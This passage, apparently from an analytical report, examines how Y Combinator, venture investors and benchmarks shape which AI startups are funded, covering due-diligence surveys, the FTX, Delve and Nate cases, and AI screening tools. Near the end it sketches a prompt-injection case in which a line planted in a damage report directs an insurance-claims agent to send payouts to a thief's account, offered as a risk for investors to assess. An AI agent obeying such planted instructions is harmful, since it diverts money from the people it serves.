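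The companies clustered much more clearly by occupation. The five occupations with the most matches were computer and information systems managers, programmers, systems engineers, software testers and business intelligence analysts. Founders and investors seem to have concentrated on software and data work regardless of what the people who do that work wanted.

Workers' wishes may have little effect because workers rarely buy the product. An insurer buys Cormorant's agent to cut costs and process claims faster. If its clerks lose work they enjoyed, that loss is an externality, and neither Cormorant nor its investors have a financial reason to consider it.

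### Startups where AI still struggles

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI agents can do rather than relying on experts' opinions. Its 130 tasks, in 35 occupations, are based on the duties that workers in Shao's survey most wanted to hand over. In one task, the agent plays a web administrator after a break-in and must reconstruct the attack from server logs, work out which security fixes nobody had made, and write safer settings. An AI judge awards points only when every step in a chain of reasoning is right. The best of 36 combinations of model and software, which used Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks.

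Li and colleagues then had a language model match 2,089 YC companies to the 35 occupations. Occupations in which agents scored lower tended to have more startups, with a correlation of −0.34 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation for research papers about AI agents was −0.15.

The pattern could reflect useful ambition. Few customers need a startup for work that a general-purpose model already does well, so a specialist has the most to add where the model fails. Cormorant may have a business because ordinary agents get freight claims wrong. But the same correlation would appear if founders were selling products that don't work yet and investors were relying on one another's verdicts instead of checking. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow the startups in the low-scoring occupations to see whether their products came to do the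 work and whether customers renewed their contracts.

The correlation is also weak. It accounts for about 12% of the variation in startup numbers between occupations, and with only 35 occupations, it could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to −0.6. Each occupation's score comes from about two tasks. Some of the companies date back to 2006, while the tested models came out in 2025 and 2026, so many founders chose their market long before anyone could have known the scores.

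Li and colleagues chose the 35 occupations because workers were keen to delegate and total wages were high, so their results can't show whether startups avoid work that people want to keep. Startups leaned more than academic researchers towards customer service representatives, by 4.6 percentage points, and financial managers, by 4.4 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to the money in those fields.

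### Clerks, lawyers and surgeons

YC's directory can also help measure which jobs AI is likely to change. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024) paired each of 958 AI startups that YC had funded up to March 2024 with short descriptions of 1,016 occupations. For every pair, they asked the language model Llama 3 whether the startup's product could directly replace people in some of the job's tasks. A job's exposure is the share of startups for which the model answered yes.

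General office clerks had the highest startup-based exposure scores. Data scientists, computer and information systems managers and market research analysts were also near the top, while athletes, magistrate judges and pediatric surgeons were among the lowest. Database administrators and lawyers score almost the same on a widely used index of what AI could do in theory, but on the startup-based measure database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05. Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest that startups stay away from courts and operating theaters because mistakes there have serious consequences and people want a human to be accountable.

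By the paper's definition, a score of 0.8 means that about 770 of the 958 startups could take over part of a database administrator's job. One of the 958 organizes corporate events. Llama 3 probably answered yes too often, so the ranking of jobs is more informative than the scores. The researchers got a similar ranking with a stricter question, but they used the same model.

They also acknowledge that they can't separate founders' interest in a field from YC's own preferences. If many founders had applied with tools for lawyers and YC had rejected them, lawyers would still look safe.

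Fenoaltea and colleagues expected expert roles to stay relatively shielded in the short term. Two years later, founders were entering some high-stakes professions by setting up whole firms instead of selling tools to existing ones. Pinggy's *What Y Combinator Is Funding in 2026* (2026), a count on a software vendor's blog, describes a radiology practice built around AI, an insurer with no human underwriters and an accounting firm that aims to replace the Big Four.

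Fenoaltea's index and Shao's matching both rank information systems managers near the top. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because both draw on YC's directory and O*NET and use a language model to interpret short company descriptions.

### How the product mix has changed

Fashions in YC's batches can pass quickly. Sherwood News counted 33 crypto startups in 2022 and only one in a later batch. AI agents may be following a milder version of the same course. Chepenko, in *YC W26 Batch Breakdown*, a report from a company that sells startup data, puts agents at about half of the Spring and Summer 2025 batches and 19% of the Winter 2026 batch. (For Spring, the figures given are 67 of 144 companies, which is 47%, not the 49% stated.)

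Pinggy's count covers 208 companies, 197 from Summer 2026 and 11 from the next two batches. Pinggy made the count in August, before YC had listed all 236 Summer companies that Hamamoto counted.

| Product type | Winter 2026 (Chepenko, 199 companies) | Mostly Summer 2026 (Pinggy, 208 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 37 (19%) | no such category |
| AI applications for one industry | no such category | 33 (16%) |
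| Developer tools | 29 (15%) | 24 (12%) |
| AI infrastructure, data and research | 20 (10%) | 32 (15%) |
| Hardware (Winter) or robotics (Summer) | 18 (9%) | 32 (15%) |
| Finance | 11 (6%) | 23 (11%) |
| Healthcare | about 28 (14%), also counted in other rows | 19 (9%) |
| Consumer apps | 5 (3%) | 5 (2%) |

The move towards physical products is probably real, because Chepenko's hardware group is smaller than Pinggy's robotics group even though it is defined more broadly. Chepenko's group includes drones, wearable devices and four space companies, while Pinggy counts 16 defense, energy and industrial companies separately from robotics.

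The fall in agents is harder to judge. An AI receptionist for dentists could count as an agent, a healthcare company or an application for one industry. Without healthcare, which overlaps the other groups, the groups Chepenko gives numbers for cover only 125 of the 199 companies, so the 19% depends on how the other 74 were classified. Some of the decline may also be a change of vocabulary, since "AI agent" was a fashionable way to describe a product in 2025 and a similar company in 2026 might call itself an AI-native firm.

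Founders have also started working on problems that agents create. One Summer 2026 startup lets developers direct several coding agents through a group chat, and others provide agents with debit cards, file systems and proof of identity. These products need many customers who already use agents. If investors overestimated that demand when they crowded into agents in 2025, they are repeating the mistake by funding these products.

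### Does YC get what it asks for?

YC also tells founders what it wants to fund, in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list that it now updates for each batch. By the count of a user called hooda, in *Y Combinator Requests for Startups, 2008–2026*, it has published 198 requests since 2008. The recent lists have changed direction quickly:

- Fall 2025 had six requests, all for companies built with AI, according to Sherry, in *Here’s What Y Combinator Is Looking For in AI Startups Right Now*. One, described in VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups 2025* (2025), was for retraining workers as electricians and welders.
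- Spring 2026 asked for AI-native hedge funds and agencies, stablecoin services and software for product managers, among other things.
- Summer 2026 had 15 requests, including manufacturing with lunar soil and defenses against drones.
- Winter 2027, the latest, asks for hardware, infrastructure and specialized software that bring AI into factories, data centers, government and space.

The Next Web called the change in YC's requests between spring and summer the most dramatic since YC began publishing them. It counted eight spring requests and described several as software businesses with AI bolted on. But a forum post, *Y Combinator offers 7 startups ideas they want to fund (Spring 2026)*, lists ten despite its title. These include modern metal mills and AI guidance for physical work, so the turn towards the physical world had already begun by spring.

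Pinggy compared the 13 requests for Fall 2026 with its list of mostly Summer companies. The list covered seven of the requests well. For example, a request for computing at sea matched Atomarine, which plans floating nuclear-powered data centers. The other six, including those for consumer products and crypto, had few matches.

The Summer founders had applied by early May, before the Fall list, so the good matches can't show that requests influence what founders build. They fit better with YC writing its requests after seeing what promising applicants are working on. Similarly, the Winter 2026 batch already had 18 hardware companies before YC asked for metal mills in the spring and lunar manufacturing in the summer.

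A fairer comparison starts with the requests and looks at a later batch. The Spring 2026 list came out around February, about three months before the Summer deadline. Several companies in Pinggy's data fit its request for AI-native agencies, including two accounting firms, a dental practice and the radiology practice. Almost none fit its request for stablecoin services, since only three of the 208 companies use the crypto label. With ten broad themes and two hundred companies, some matches would occur by chance. Founders could also rewrite an application in three months more easily than they could start a company. They could respond to the request by calling their accounting software an "AI-native accounting firm" without changing much of what they build.

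In its Fall 2026 list, YC asked for consumer AI, which made up only 5 of the 208 companies. The Fall batch is an early test of whether the request helped.

Requests could matter more through their effect on other investors. VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups* (2026), written by an investor, argues that funds tend to herd, so if YC named security for AI agents as the hottest new category, several startups in it would soon get funding. Such funds would be delegating to YC their judgment of a whole field, before any particular company had been through selection. The post gives no figures. DataTribe found that AI security made up more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals, which is consistent with herding, but a simpler explanation is that companies using agents need to protect them.

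### Models, budgets and founders

Even a large change in a batch doesn't show who caused it. Suppose YC receives 10,000 applications from agent startups and 1,000 from robotics startups one year, and admits 1% of each. The next year it admits 40 agent startups and 30 robotics startups. In these invented figures, two quite different histories lead to the same batch:

| | Agent startups | Robotics startups |
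|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 admitted from 10,000 | 10 admitted from 1,000 |
| Year two, if founders changed their plans | 40 admitted from 4,000 (1%) | 30 admitted from 3,000 (1%) |
| Year two, if YC changed its taste | 40 admitted from 10,000 (0.4%) | 30 admitted from 1,000 (3%) |

YC's application records would separate founders' choices of product from YC's own preferences, but its public directory lists only the companies it accepted. With so many applicants for each place, YC could fill a batch with almost any kind of product it liked.

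YC's direct influence on the whole market is smaller, because its companies are a small fraction of the startups that raise venture money for the first time each year. It can change what other startups build only if founders or investors outside the programme follow its lead.

A new model from a large laboratory can act as a technology shock, giving many founders the same idea for an agent at once. The laboratories then start selling their own agents, and founders look for products that the next release won't make obsolete. Chepenko similarly explains the turn to hardware and science as a move to products that nobody can copy in a weekend. If this explanation is right, accelerators that ignore YC should have changed direction at about the same time.

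The laboratories are also customers of startups. Eight of the 20 AI infrastructure companies in the Winter 2026 batch were building training data or simulated environments in which models practice. Founders would build these products as long as the laboratories bought them, regardless of what YC requested.

Customers' budgets could explain the emphasis on customer service and finance, where employers can see what they would save, and why workers' wishes have so little influence. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations keenest on automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. No accelerator chose those uses, so use can differ from workers' wishes even without a gatekeeper. But some of those occupations may employ few people, in which case a small share of use would be normal.

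Founders also tend to build for the work they know, which probably explains much of the concentration on programmers and software testers. Someone who has worked only in software firms is unlikely to know the problems of a freight office. In Winter 2026, hardware founders often came from Tesla, SpaceX and Apple, while founders of agent companies had a median of only 4.8 years' experience, and many had worked at Amazon or Meta.

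Gatekeepers have more influence under this explanation than under the other two, because YC chooses the founders. If its partners come to prefer engineers from SpaceX, they will end up with more space companies even if they never consider which products the world needs. In the AngelList experiment, investors responded most clearly to founders' backgrounds, so later investors may reinforce the effect.

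### Test scores as a signal to funders

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, could steer money in a similar way. Investors can use scores to screen startups, and the people who design the test decide what earns a high score. YC's Winter 2026 batch may be an example. YC admitted Confluence Technologies, which had scored 97.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of general reasoning. The batch also included the foundation that runs the test and Ndea, a laboratory whose co-founder designed the test's original version. The score may have helped Confluence get in, or YC's partners may simply have liked the field.

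*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six invented AI laboratories, 13 benchmarks, 51 customer groups and four types of funder over 40 months. When the laboratories decide which abilities to improve, they give 80% of the weight to what they think the benchmarks reward and 20% to what customers want. On average, the benchmarks put about 26% of their weight on reasoning, compared with 18% for customers, and 17% on communication, compared with 27% for customers at the start. The laboratories therefore put more effort into reasoning than their customers need, and funding that followed the scores would let them do so faster.

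The simulation can't show whether real funders follow scores, because Dave and colleagues wrote the funders' behavior into it. In the rule-based version, a venture fund rates a laboratory by its growth in market share, its current share, the mood of the news, the risk of incidents and the fund's need to diversify. Benchmark scores aren't in that formula and affect the fund only because customers and journalists react to them.

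The main experiment instead varied whether the benchmarks' contents were public or secret. When language models played the laboratories and funders, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. In a side experiment, laboratories could pay for extra attempts at a benchmark. This made the market slightly more concentrated under fixed rules and slightly less concentrated when language models made the decisions, but only two of these runs used language models, and neither effect was firmly established. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Its laboratories are also modeled on companies such as OpenAI and Google, so it offers little evidence about a seed investor considering Cormorant.

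### The missing experiment

None of these studies could show what founders would have built if the gatekeepers had chosen or asked differently. YC could test this by drafting 60 requests for startups over several editions, publishing 30 at random and keeping the rest private. New models and customers' budgets should affect both groups about equally, so a lasting difference between them would point to an effect of publication. Applications in each category would show whether founders respond, admissions would show whether YC favors what it asked for, and deals by other funds would show whether investors follow.

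The experiment wouldn't need to be much larger than that. If a typical category drew 100 applications, and categories varied by about 40, the averages of the two groups would usually differ by about 10 through chance. A rise to 130 in the published categories would clearly exceed that. The effect would be weaker if some founders had already heard the partners' views elsewhere. Researchers would also have to look at the products a year later to find out whether founders had changed their products or only their pitches.

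A cheaper test could use existing records. Howell's data on startup competitions include judges' scores for winners and losers, so researchers could compare narrow winners with narrow losers working on similar products and count how many new startups entered each field afterwards. If more people start companies like the winners' than like the losers', the judges have influenced what other founders build. Researchers would have to count startups that never raised money, which YC's directory leaves out, and sort products into the same categories every year.

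## What investors check before they invest: surveys and failed companies

Deal records and product directories show which companies investors chose, but not what they checked before investing. For *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues asked 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms about this between November 2015 and March 2016, well before the AI boom.

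### What investors say they do

Most deals reached the firms through people they already knew. Over 30% came through professional contacts, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies the firms had already backed. The firms found almost 30% by searching, and companies approached the firms first in only 10%. A referral from another investor includes that investor's opinion of the company, which is better evidence if the investor is also putting in money than if they have turned the company down.

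For each investment it makes, a firm considers about 100 companies. It meets the managers of about 25, discusses about eight at a partners' meeting and starts formal due diligence on about four. It offers terms to an average of 1.7 companies to make one investment, because some founders choose another fund.

The average deal takes 83 days to close, during which the investing firm spends 118 hours on due diligence and calls ten references. Early-stage firms spend less time than late-stage firms and call fewer references, eight compared with 13. At an assumed $250 an hour, 118 hours cost about $30,000, the same as a full check in the earlier example, where ten investors each left the checking to the others.

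The founders matter most in the decision. The management team was an important factor for 95% of firms and the most important one for 47%, while 37% ranked something about the business first, such as its product or market. Financial analysis plays a small part early on. Among early-stage firms, 17% use no financial measure to judge a deal and 31% don't forecast the company's cash flow. Skipping this analysis may be reasonable, since investors report that fewer than 30% of their companies meet their projections. Almost half of respondents said they often make decisions on gut feeling, but only one in ten analyze their past decisions quantitatively, so few can tell how often those gut decisions were right.

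Hardly any of the investors surveyed described themselves as followers. Their firms share 65% of their investments with other firms, and the main reasons they gave were limited capital (39%), a partner's complementary expertise (33%) and spreading risk (24%). Relying on a partner's expertise is a sensible form of delegated judgment, as when a fund that knows logistics lets one that knows software assess the software. Only 3% said that competition from other investors was the main influence on the price they offered. Most also believed that their limited partners cared more about absolute returns than about how a fund compared with others, which would give them less reason to copy rivals to protect their reputations.

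But investors may not notice, or may not admit, that a famous name swayed them. Their answers about "unicorns", private companies valued at over $1 billion, suggest that belief and behavior can differ. Of the respondents, 91% thought unicorns were overvalued, and the nearly 40% who had invested in one were just as likely to think so. To be seen in the right companies, a fund might well pay a price it thought too high. But many of these funds probably bought their shares years earlier, when the company was cheap, and were judging its current price.

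The sample leans towards successful firms. It includes 38 of the 50 most active venture firms. Response rates ranged from 37% among business graduates of the University of Chicago to 4% among investors found through a commercial database. Respondents estimated their own hours and may have remembered their most careful deals best. At least half said their fund's performance was in the top quarter, an answer that Gompers and colleagues considered too unreliable to use.

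### Fewer hours when rivals are interested

*Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024) uses anonymous phone location data, which don't depend on investors' memories, to estimate how long investors and startup employees met before about 22,000 US deals made from 2018 to 2023. A phone that is near a venture firm's office on at least five working days a month, for two months, probably belongs to someone who works there. Fu and Taylor count a meeting when that phone spends time at a startup's office, or when a startup employee's phone spends time at the investor's office. They add up the hours over the 18 months before the investment.

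For deals with at least one detected meeting, the average was 32 hours, and the median was much lower. The method misses phone calls, video meetings and the work investors do at their desks, so the 32 hours don't contradict the 118 in the survey. It may also count meetings that never happened, because it treats any phone within 200 meters of an office as being there, and in central San Francisco that area includes many other businesses. Fu and Taylor argue that such errors mostly add noise rather than create the patterns they found.

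| Difference between deals | Difference in hours of meetings |
|---|---|
| Twice as many other investors meeting the startup | 13% fewer |
| Twice as many recent deals per investment professional | 22% fewer |
| A sector much busier than usual (by one standard deviation) | 15% to 34% fewer |

Fu and Taylor argue that investors check less when they have rivals because they risk losing the deal to a faster one. Cormorant's lead investor faced the same risk. An investor in an information cascade would also check less, but because other investors' interest left less to find out.

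Fu and Taylor found that results varied more among deals with fewer hours of meetings, which suggests that the investors in those deals knew less about the startups. This is evidence against the idea that other investors' interest is a good substitute for meetings, but it isn't conclusive, because the startups that are hardest to check may also be the riskiest.

Investors who check less can misjudge how much to put into each startup, which makes the results vary more. Suppose an investor has $8 million for two startups and would do best to put $6 million into one and $2 million into the other. An investor who can't tell them apart gives each $4 million. The better startup then has too little money, so each dollar earns a lot, while the other has too much, so each dollar earns little. Fu and Taylor measure the return per dollar as the rise in a startup's valuation by the next round, divided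 by the amount invested. Cormorant, which raised $4 million at a $40 million valuation and was worth $60 million just before its Series A, would score 5.

They estimate that doubling due diligence hours adds value equal to about 6% of the amount invested, or nearly 20% under other assumptions. For Cormorant's lead investor, 6% of $2.5 million is $150,000, five times the assumed cost of another 118 hours. For one of the smaller investors, who put in about $125,000, it is $7,500. The estimate comes from a simple model, and the underlying scores depend on the price of the next round, which herding can inflate.

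### Whether checking pays

In most of Fu and Taylor's tests, the hours an investor spent on due diligence had no clear link with the average return. In some, deals that received more hours did worse. Investors with better records of successful exits spent more time on due diligence, but the success may have come first. Founders will wait longer for a famous fund than for an unknown one, so the famous fund has more time to be thorough.

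Figures for angel investors look much more dramatic. In *One Factor That Improves Angel Investment Returns By 7x*, Watson reanalyzed the data from a 2007 study of angel groups. Investments made after less than five hours of due diligence returned $0.80 for every dollar, while those made after more than 40 hours returned $7.10. Watson also found that the chance of a big win was 26% at 40 hours, compared with 8% at five, and that the share of investments that lost money was almost 40% lower.

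Watson left out every return above 100 times the money invested, and acknowledges that including them would have raised the figure for the least-checked investments. The effect could be large. If 100 investments return $0.80 per dollar on average, adding one that returns 150 times its cost raises the average to $2.28. Because the analysis omits the biggest winners, it can't show whether investors make more money by checking more or by checking less.

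More promising companies may also get more hours of checking. Angels often stop as soon as they find a serious problem, and they spend longer on companies they like and on larger investments. A company that an angel checked for 40 hours was probably better than average to begin with. Watson also has a commercial interest, since his company, Fundify, sells summaries that save angels the first few hours of due diligence.

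*Better Angels* (2024) offers evidence that some angels are better investors than others, and that due diligence is only part of the reason. Lasting differences between investors accounted for about 45% of the variation in returns. Some angels saw better startups, and would have done well even by choosing among them at random. The study also looked at angels' returns in the stock market, where everyone can buy much the same shares, and found signs that some were better at due diligence. An angel who copies a successful one may therefore be copying good judgment, or may only be copying choices from a set of startups that the follower will never see.

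Due diligence can also affect the startups that investors turn down. González-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues (2022), in *Failed Venture Capital Fundraising Campaigns and Startup Growth*, studied nearly 2,000 applicants to a British seed fund. A later version of the research used the fund's random assignment of reviewers to isolate the effect of due diligence. Rejected startups that had gone through due diligence grew faster over the next two years but were also more likely to close. Founders seem to have learned about better website technology from the process. When investors skip checks because someone else has vouched for a company, founders also lose this benefit, and investors have no reason to take that loss into account.

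### Investors who want responsible AI but can't assess it

An investor in an AI startup may also want to know how its system behaves, how secure it is and where its data came from. Reframe Venture surveyed 56 venture investors about this between September 2025 and February 2026, in partnership with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC. All three organizations promote responsible investment. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of the investors believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Among those with more than five years' experience, 83% believed this.

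Far fewer felt able to act on that belief. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe's research lead, reports that only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as "good". About a quarter (27%) thought their firm had enough expertise, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance matters in general.

Only about 41 investors held the majority view, and about eight rated their firm's risk assessment as good. Even in a random sample of 56, the 73% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and investors who choose to answer questions about responsible AI probably care about it more than most. Fehlinger works for Project Liberty Institute, and Reframe offers investors training and a due diligence tool, so the sponsors benefit if investors decide that responsible AI is profitable and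 that they need help with it.

The low ratings are more convincing than the belief in profits, because investors have little reason to understate their own firm's abilities. If even interested investors can't assess an AI system, less interested ones are unlikely to do better. The belief could be true even if responsible practices don't cause success, since a well-run company may be both careful with data and good at selling.

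Limited partners could push funds to learn. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, also by Fehlinger, reports a survey launched in February 2025 in which three in four limited partners were concerned about the systemic risks of AI across their funds' portfolios. About half of the 56 venture investors expected the subject to come up when they next raised money. The limited partners' survey was part of the same campaign organized by Reframe, Project Liberty Institute and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, so it probably has the same bias towards people who were already interested.

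### Proxy due diligence and FTX

Aran and Packin think that venture investors are generally no longer as careful as Gompers and colleagues' survey found. They cite research from the boom of the early 2020s, when investors made fewer reference calls or none and often skipped background checks. Investors required a formal legal opinion in only about half of venture deals, down from about three-quarters three years before. Before Uber went public in 2019, Morgan Stanley offered its richest clients a $475 million fund of Uber shares while admitting to "limited due diligence".

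Part of their explanation comes from research by Cumming and MacIntosh after the dot-com crash. In a boom, money flows into venture funds faster than the funds can find experienced managers, so each manager handles more companies and spends less time on each. Fu and Taylor's finding about busy investors supports this. New kinds of investor also sped up the process in the recent boom. Tiger Global, a hedge fund, sometimes finished its checks within days.

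Competition also changed which questions investors asked. Founders with several offers could choose the investor who was easiest to deal with, and discussing a founder's vision builds a better relationship than asking for bank statements. Aran and Packin argue that investors therefore learned to judge whether a product might succeed on a huge scale, but neglected to check whether the founder was telling the truth. Venture funds have to accept that new products may fail, but they gain nothing by accepting fraud. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, warned in 2016 that newcomers were treating well-known investors' names as a proxy for due diligence.

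Their main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. It had raised over $2 billion from investors including Sequoia, Lightspeed, SoftBank, BlackRock and Tiger Global. John Ray, who took over the bankrupt company, found no proper accounts, inexperienced financial officers and weak controls over customers' money. FTX also had close ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

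The evidence that FTX's investors relied on one another is weaker. Sequoia described its checks as rigorous, invested $214 million and didn't discover the problems between FTX and Alameda. Aran and Packin infer that time pressure in 2021 probably led Sequoia's team to rely on reputation and on other investors. But at least one investor, Tiger Global, paid the consulting firm Bain to examine FTX before investing $38 million. Even when a famous investor has checked a company, the check may not have covered what matters to later investors.

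A useful check would have been to ask for audited accounts of both companies and a list of every loan between them. A founder willing to lie could have forged the documents, but auditors' reports are harder to fake than a presentation, and investors would also have learned something from a refusal.

Sequoia lost its $214 million but had many other investments. FTX's customers lost access to their savings for years. The bankruptcy plan promised them the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, plus interest, so they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. A 2023 class action accused Sequoia, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm, three of FTX's investors, of lending it credibility while ignoring warning signs. The jury that convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud didn't consider this allegation.

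### Two AI companies

Delve, an AI startup founded in 2023, helped companies show that they met data protection rules such as GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and HIPAA, the American law on medical records. It also helped them get SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor describes how a company protects its customers' data. Y Combinator (YC) admitted Delve, the venture firm Insight Partners invested, and the company reached a valuation of about $300 million. According to Analytics Drift, Garry Tan, who runs YC, called it "a top YC startup", and its founders appeared on the *Forbes* list of notable people under 30.

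In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports produced through Delve were almost identical, down to their grammatical mistakes. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says the writer also accused Delve of fabricating evidence and using unaccredited overseas firms to certify its clients. Delve disputed the claims and said the reports were similar because the industry uses standard templates.

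YC then asked Delve to leave. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Tan cited a breakdown of trust, and describes the allegations as serious but still contested. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Insight deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one. These decisions show that Delve's backers were worried, but they don't prove the allegations.

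Several groups relied on one another's judgment in this case. Clients trusted Delve, and a client choosing a new supplier could be reassured that YC and Insight had backed it. The clients then gave Delve's reports to their own customers. Some of these clients sell AI products, including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, which have since said they are moving to other suppliers. An investor who accepted such a report as proof that an AI startup handled data safely was also relying on Delve. YC's decision to admit Delve was poor evidence about the audits, because YC bases admission on little more than an application and a short interview.

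An investor who compared two clients' reports would have noticed the similar wording within an hour, but could not have told whether it came from an innocent template. It would have been better to pick a claim in a report, such as a monthly test of the backups, and ask the client for the latest result. If half the reports contained an invented test, checking five clients this way would have had a 97% chance of exposing at least one.

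If the allegations are true, Delve's clients bear much of the loss. They must pay for new audits and, as Inc. points out, may have unknowingly given false assurances to large companies and governments. Delve's investors could lose what they put in, but they have other companies in their portfolios.

Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $40 million by claiming that its AI could complete purchases on almost any website. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder with fraud. They alleged that the software completed practically no purchases by itself, and that hundreds of contractors, many in the Philippines, did the work by hand. A demonstration couldn't have revealed this, because the customer saw the purchase go through either way. But an investor could have had an engineer watch ten orders pass through Nate's own systems. If software handled 90% of orders, the chance of people handling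 all ten would be one in ten billion.

Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing. They included two well-known firms, Coatue and Forerunner Ventures, whose involvement may have reassured other investors. But the charges concern what the founder told investors, not whether investors relied on one another. Nate is therefore a clearer example of investors failing to test a claim than of proxy due diligence.

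### The companies nobody investigates

Failed companies are a misleading sample because people rarely investigate how investors checked the successful ones. Suppose 1,000 startups raise money, investors properly check only 100 of them, and 2% of the companies in each group commit fraud. Reporters later uncover all 20 frauds, 18 of them at unchecked companies. Checking made no difference to the fraud rate in this example, but a reader who saw only the 20 frauds could conclude that skipping checks is dangerous.

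The same problem can hide the benefits of checking. If due diligence exposes a dishonest founder, the fund doesn't invest, the company may never raise money, and there is nothing to report. An exception is Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder was convicted of fraud in 2022. Aran and Packin cite a report on why Google Ventures, Google's investment arm, declined to invest. Its head at the time said a colleague had taken the test at a pharmacy, which was enough to raise doubts. The check took an afternoon, and the public heard about it only because other people had invested in Theranos.

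Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Many successful startups had messy accounts and inexperienced financial staff when they raised their first money. To find out whether checks prevent losses, researchers need records of the checks at every company, including the successes. Fu and Taylor's phone data come closest to this. In those data, companies that investors checked less had a wider range of results, but their average result was no lower in most tests.

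### Software that screens startups

Software can make companies easier to check, so investors might have less reason to rely on other people's checks. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, interviewed 30 people at venture firms that use AI substantially. The firms used it mainly to find companies, organize documents, compare claims with public records and draft memos, while people made the final decisions. One firm's system sorts about 1,000 startups a week and forwards a few dozen. Another firm estimated that partners look directly at only the top 5% to 7% of teams, so the software determines which teams get a person's attention.

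Some firms program their software to favor startups that others have already chosen. Their scoring systems award points to startups that have been through an accelerator or have highly regarded investors. One fund ignores the founders' characteristics and scores a startup by the past success of its earlier investors. A startup that YC admitted therefore ranks higher at every firm that awards points for accelerators, and the partner who meets it may mistake the high score for an independent opinion. Other firms give less weight to famous employers and elite universities, to keep bias towards prestigious backgrounds out of the scores. Some founders know that software is rating them and rewrite their websites to include words they think will raise their scores.

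One of the funds in the study has no investment committee and invests whenever several models agree. It never leads a round and invests only on predefined terms, so it depends on other investors to do the work of a lead investor. Hellmann and colleagues expect firms' AI tools to become more alike because the tools draw on the same widely available information, though they don't expect every firm to make the same investments. If the tools converge, the firms will make the same mistakes, like the two funds in the earlier example that used one screening tool.

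Very few studies have compared a tool's scores with what later happened to the companies. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, tested a system that a British fund manager, Sapphire Capital Partners, uses to sort applications. The system first gathers company records and the results of a fixed set of web searches. A language model then uses these and the founders' presentation to rate the company in six categories. A second pass looks for contradictions and can only lower the scores. Ordinary code caps high ratings that no outside source supports.

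The test covered 142 companies that Sapphire had backed at least three years earlier, 43 of which had become worthless. One way to judge a score is to pick one worthless company and one of the others at random, and see how often the worthless company has the lower score. Guessing would identify the worthless company 50% of the time.

| Basis for ranking the companies | How often the better company ranks higher |
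|---|---|
| Size of the fund's first investment | 51% |
| Sector, stage and first investment combined | 64% |
| Language model's ratings alone | 68% |
| Full system | 71% |

The size of the fund's first investment was meant to show how confident the fund was, but it predicted almost nothing. It may be a poor measure of confidence, because these investments qualified for British tax reliefs that limit how much a young company can raise.

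The system's advantage over the simpler methods is modest, and hindsight may explain some or all of it. The web searches weren't limited to what was available when Sapphire invested, and the model's training data ran to May 2026, when most of the results were already known. Successful companies also leave more evidence online. Outside sources supported 64% of the factual categories for companies that later more than doubled in value, compared with 38% for those that became worthless. Tang and Carson say that their results don't establish skill at screening. The test includes only companies that Sapphire chose, so it can't show whether the system would have rejected good ones. Two of the study's four authors work for Sapphire.

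The evidence that the system saves time is firmer, though it comes from only 20 new applications and two analysts. Sorting an application took an analyst 45 minutes by hand and 19 minutes with the system, including the time spent checking and correcting its report. Reviewers found that the cited sources fully supported 84% of 240 claims, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and together the reports missed nine important problems. An investor who accepted the reports without reading them would be practicing proxy due diligence, relying on software instead of a famous fund.

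At this rate, a firm that considers 100 companies for each investment would save about 43 hours per deal, more than a third of the 118 hours that Gompers and colleagues' respondents spent on due diligence. It could use those hours to call customers, test products and read accounts. But the firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed put increasing emphasis on speed because slower investors were missing deals, and a firm in that position may sign sooner instead.

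## Whether safety checks belong in early-stage AI investment

Investors call references and read accounts to protect their own money. Safety-relevant diligence examines whether a company's AI system could harm people outside the deal, through misuse, failure, poor security or dangerous capabilities. An investor can check an AI company carefully without asking about those risks. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist from a University of Tennessee fund, begins with three questions for a 15-minute call: whether the founders can give a live demo using the investor's own inputs, what their profit margin on AI revenue is, and who their three biggest customers are and what those customers use the product for each day. Good answers suggest that the product works and sells, but a company with a dangerous product could also give good answers to all three.

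### What there is to check in a two-person startup

Suppose Cormorant's agent reads shipping documents, files insurance claims, collects the payouts and sends them to the shippers. A thief could add a line to a damage report telling the agent to send the money to a different account. Language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they read, a weakness called prompt injection, so the thief wouldn't need to break into anything.

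An investor could find out most of what matters here by Demo Day, even if Cormorant has no revenue yet.

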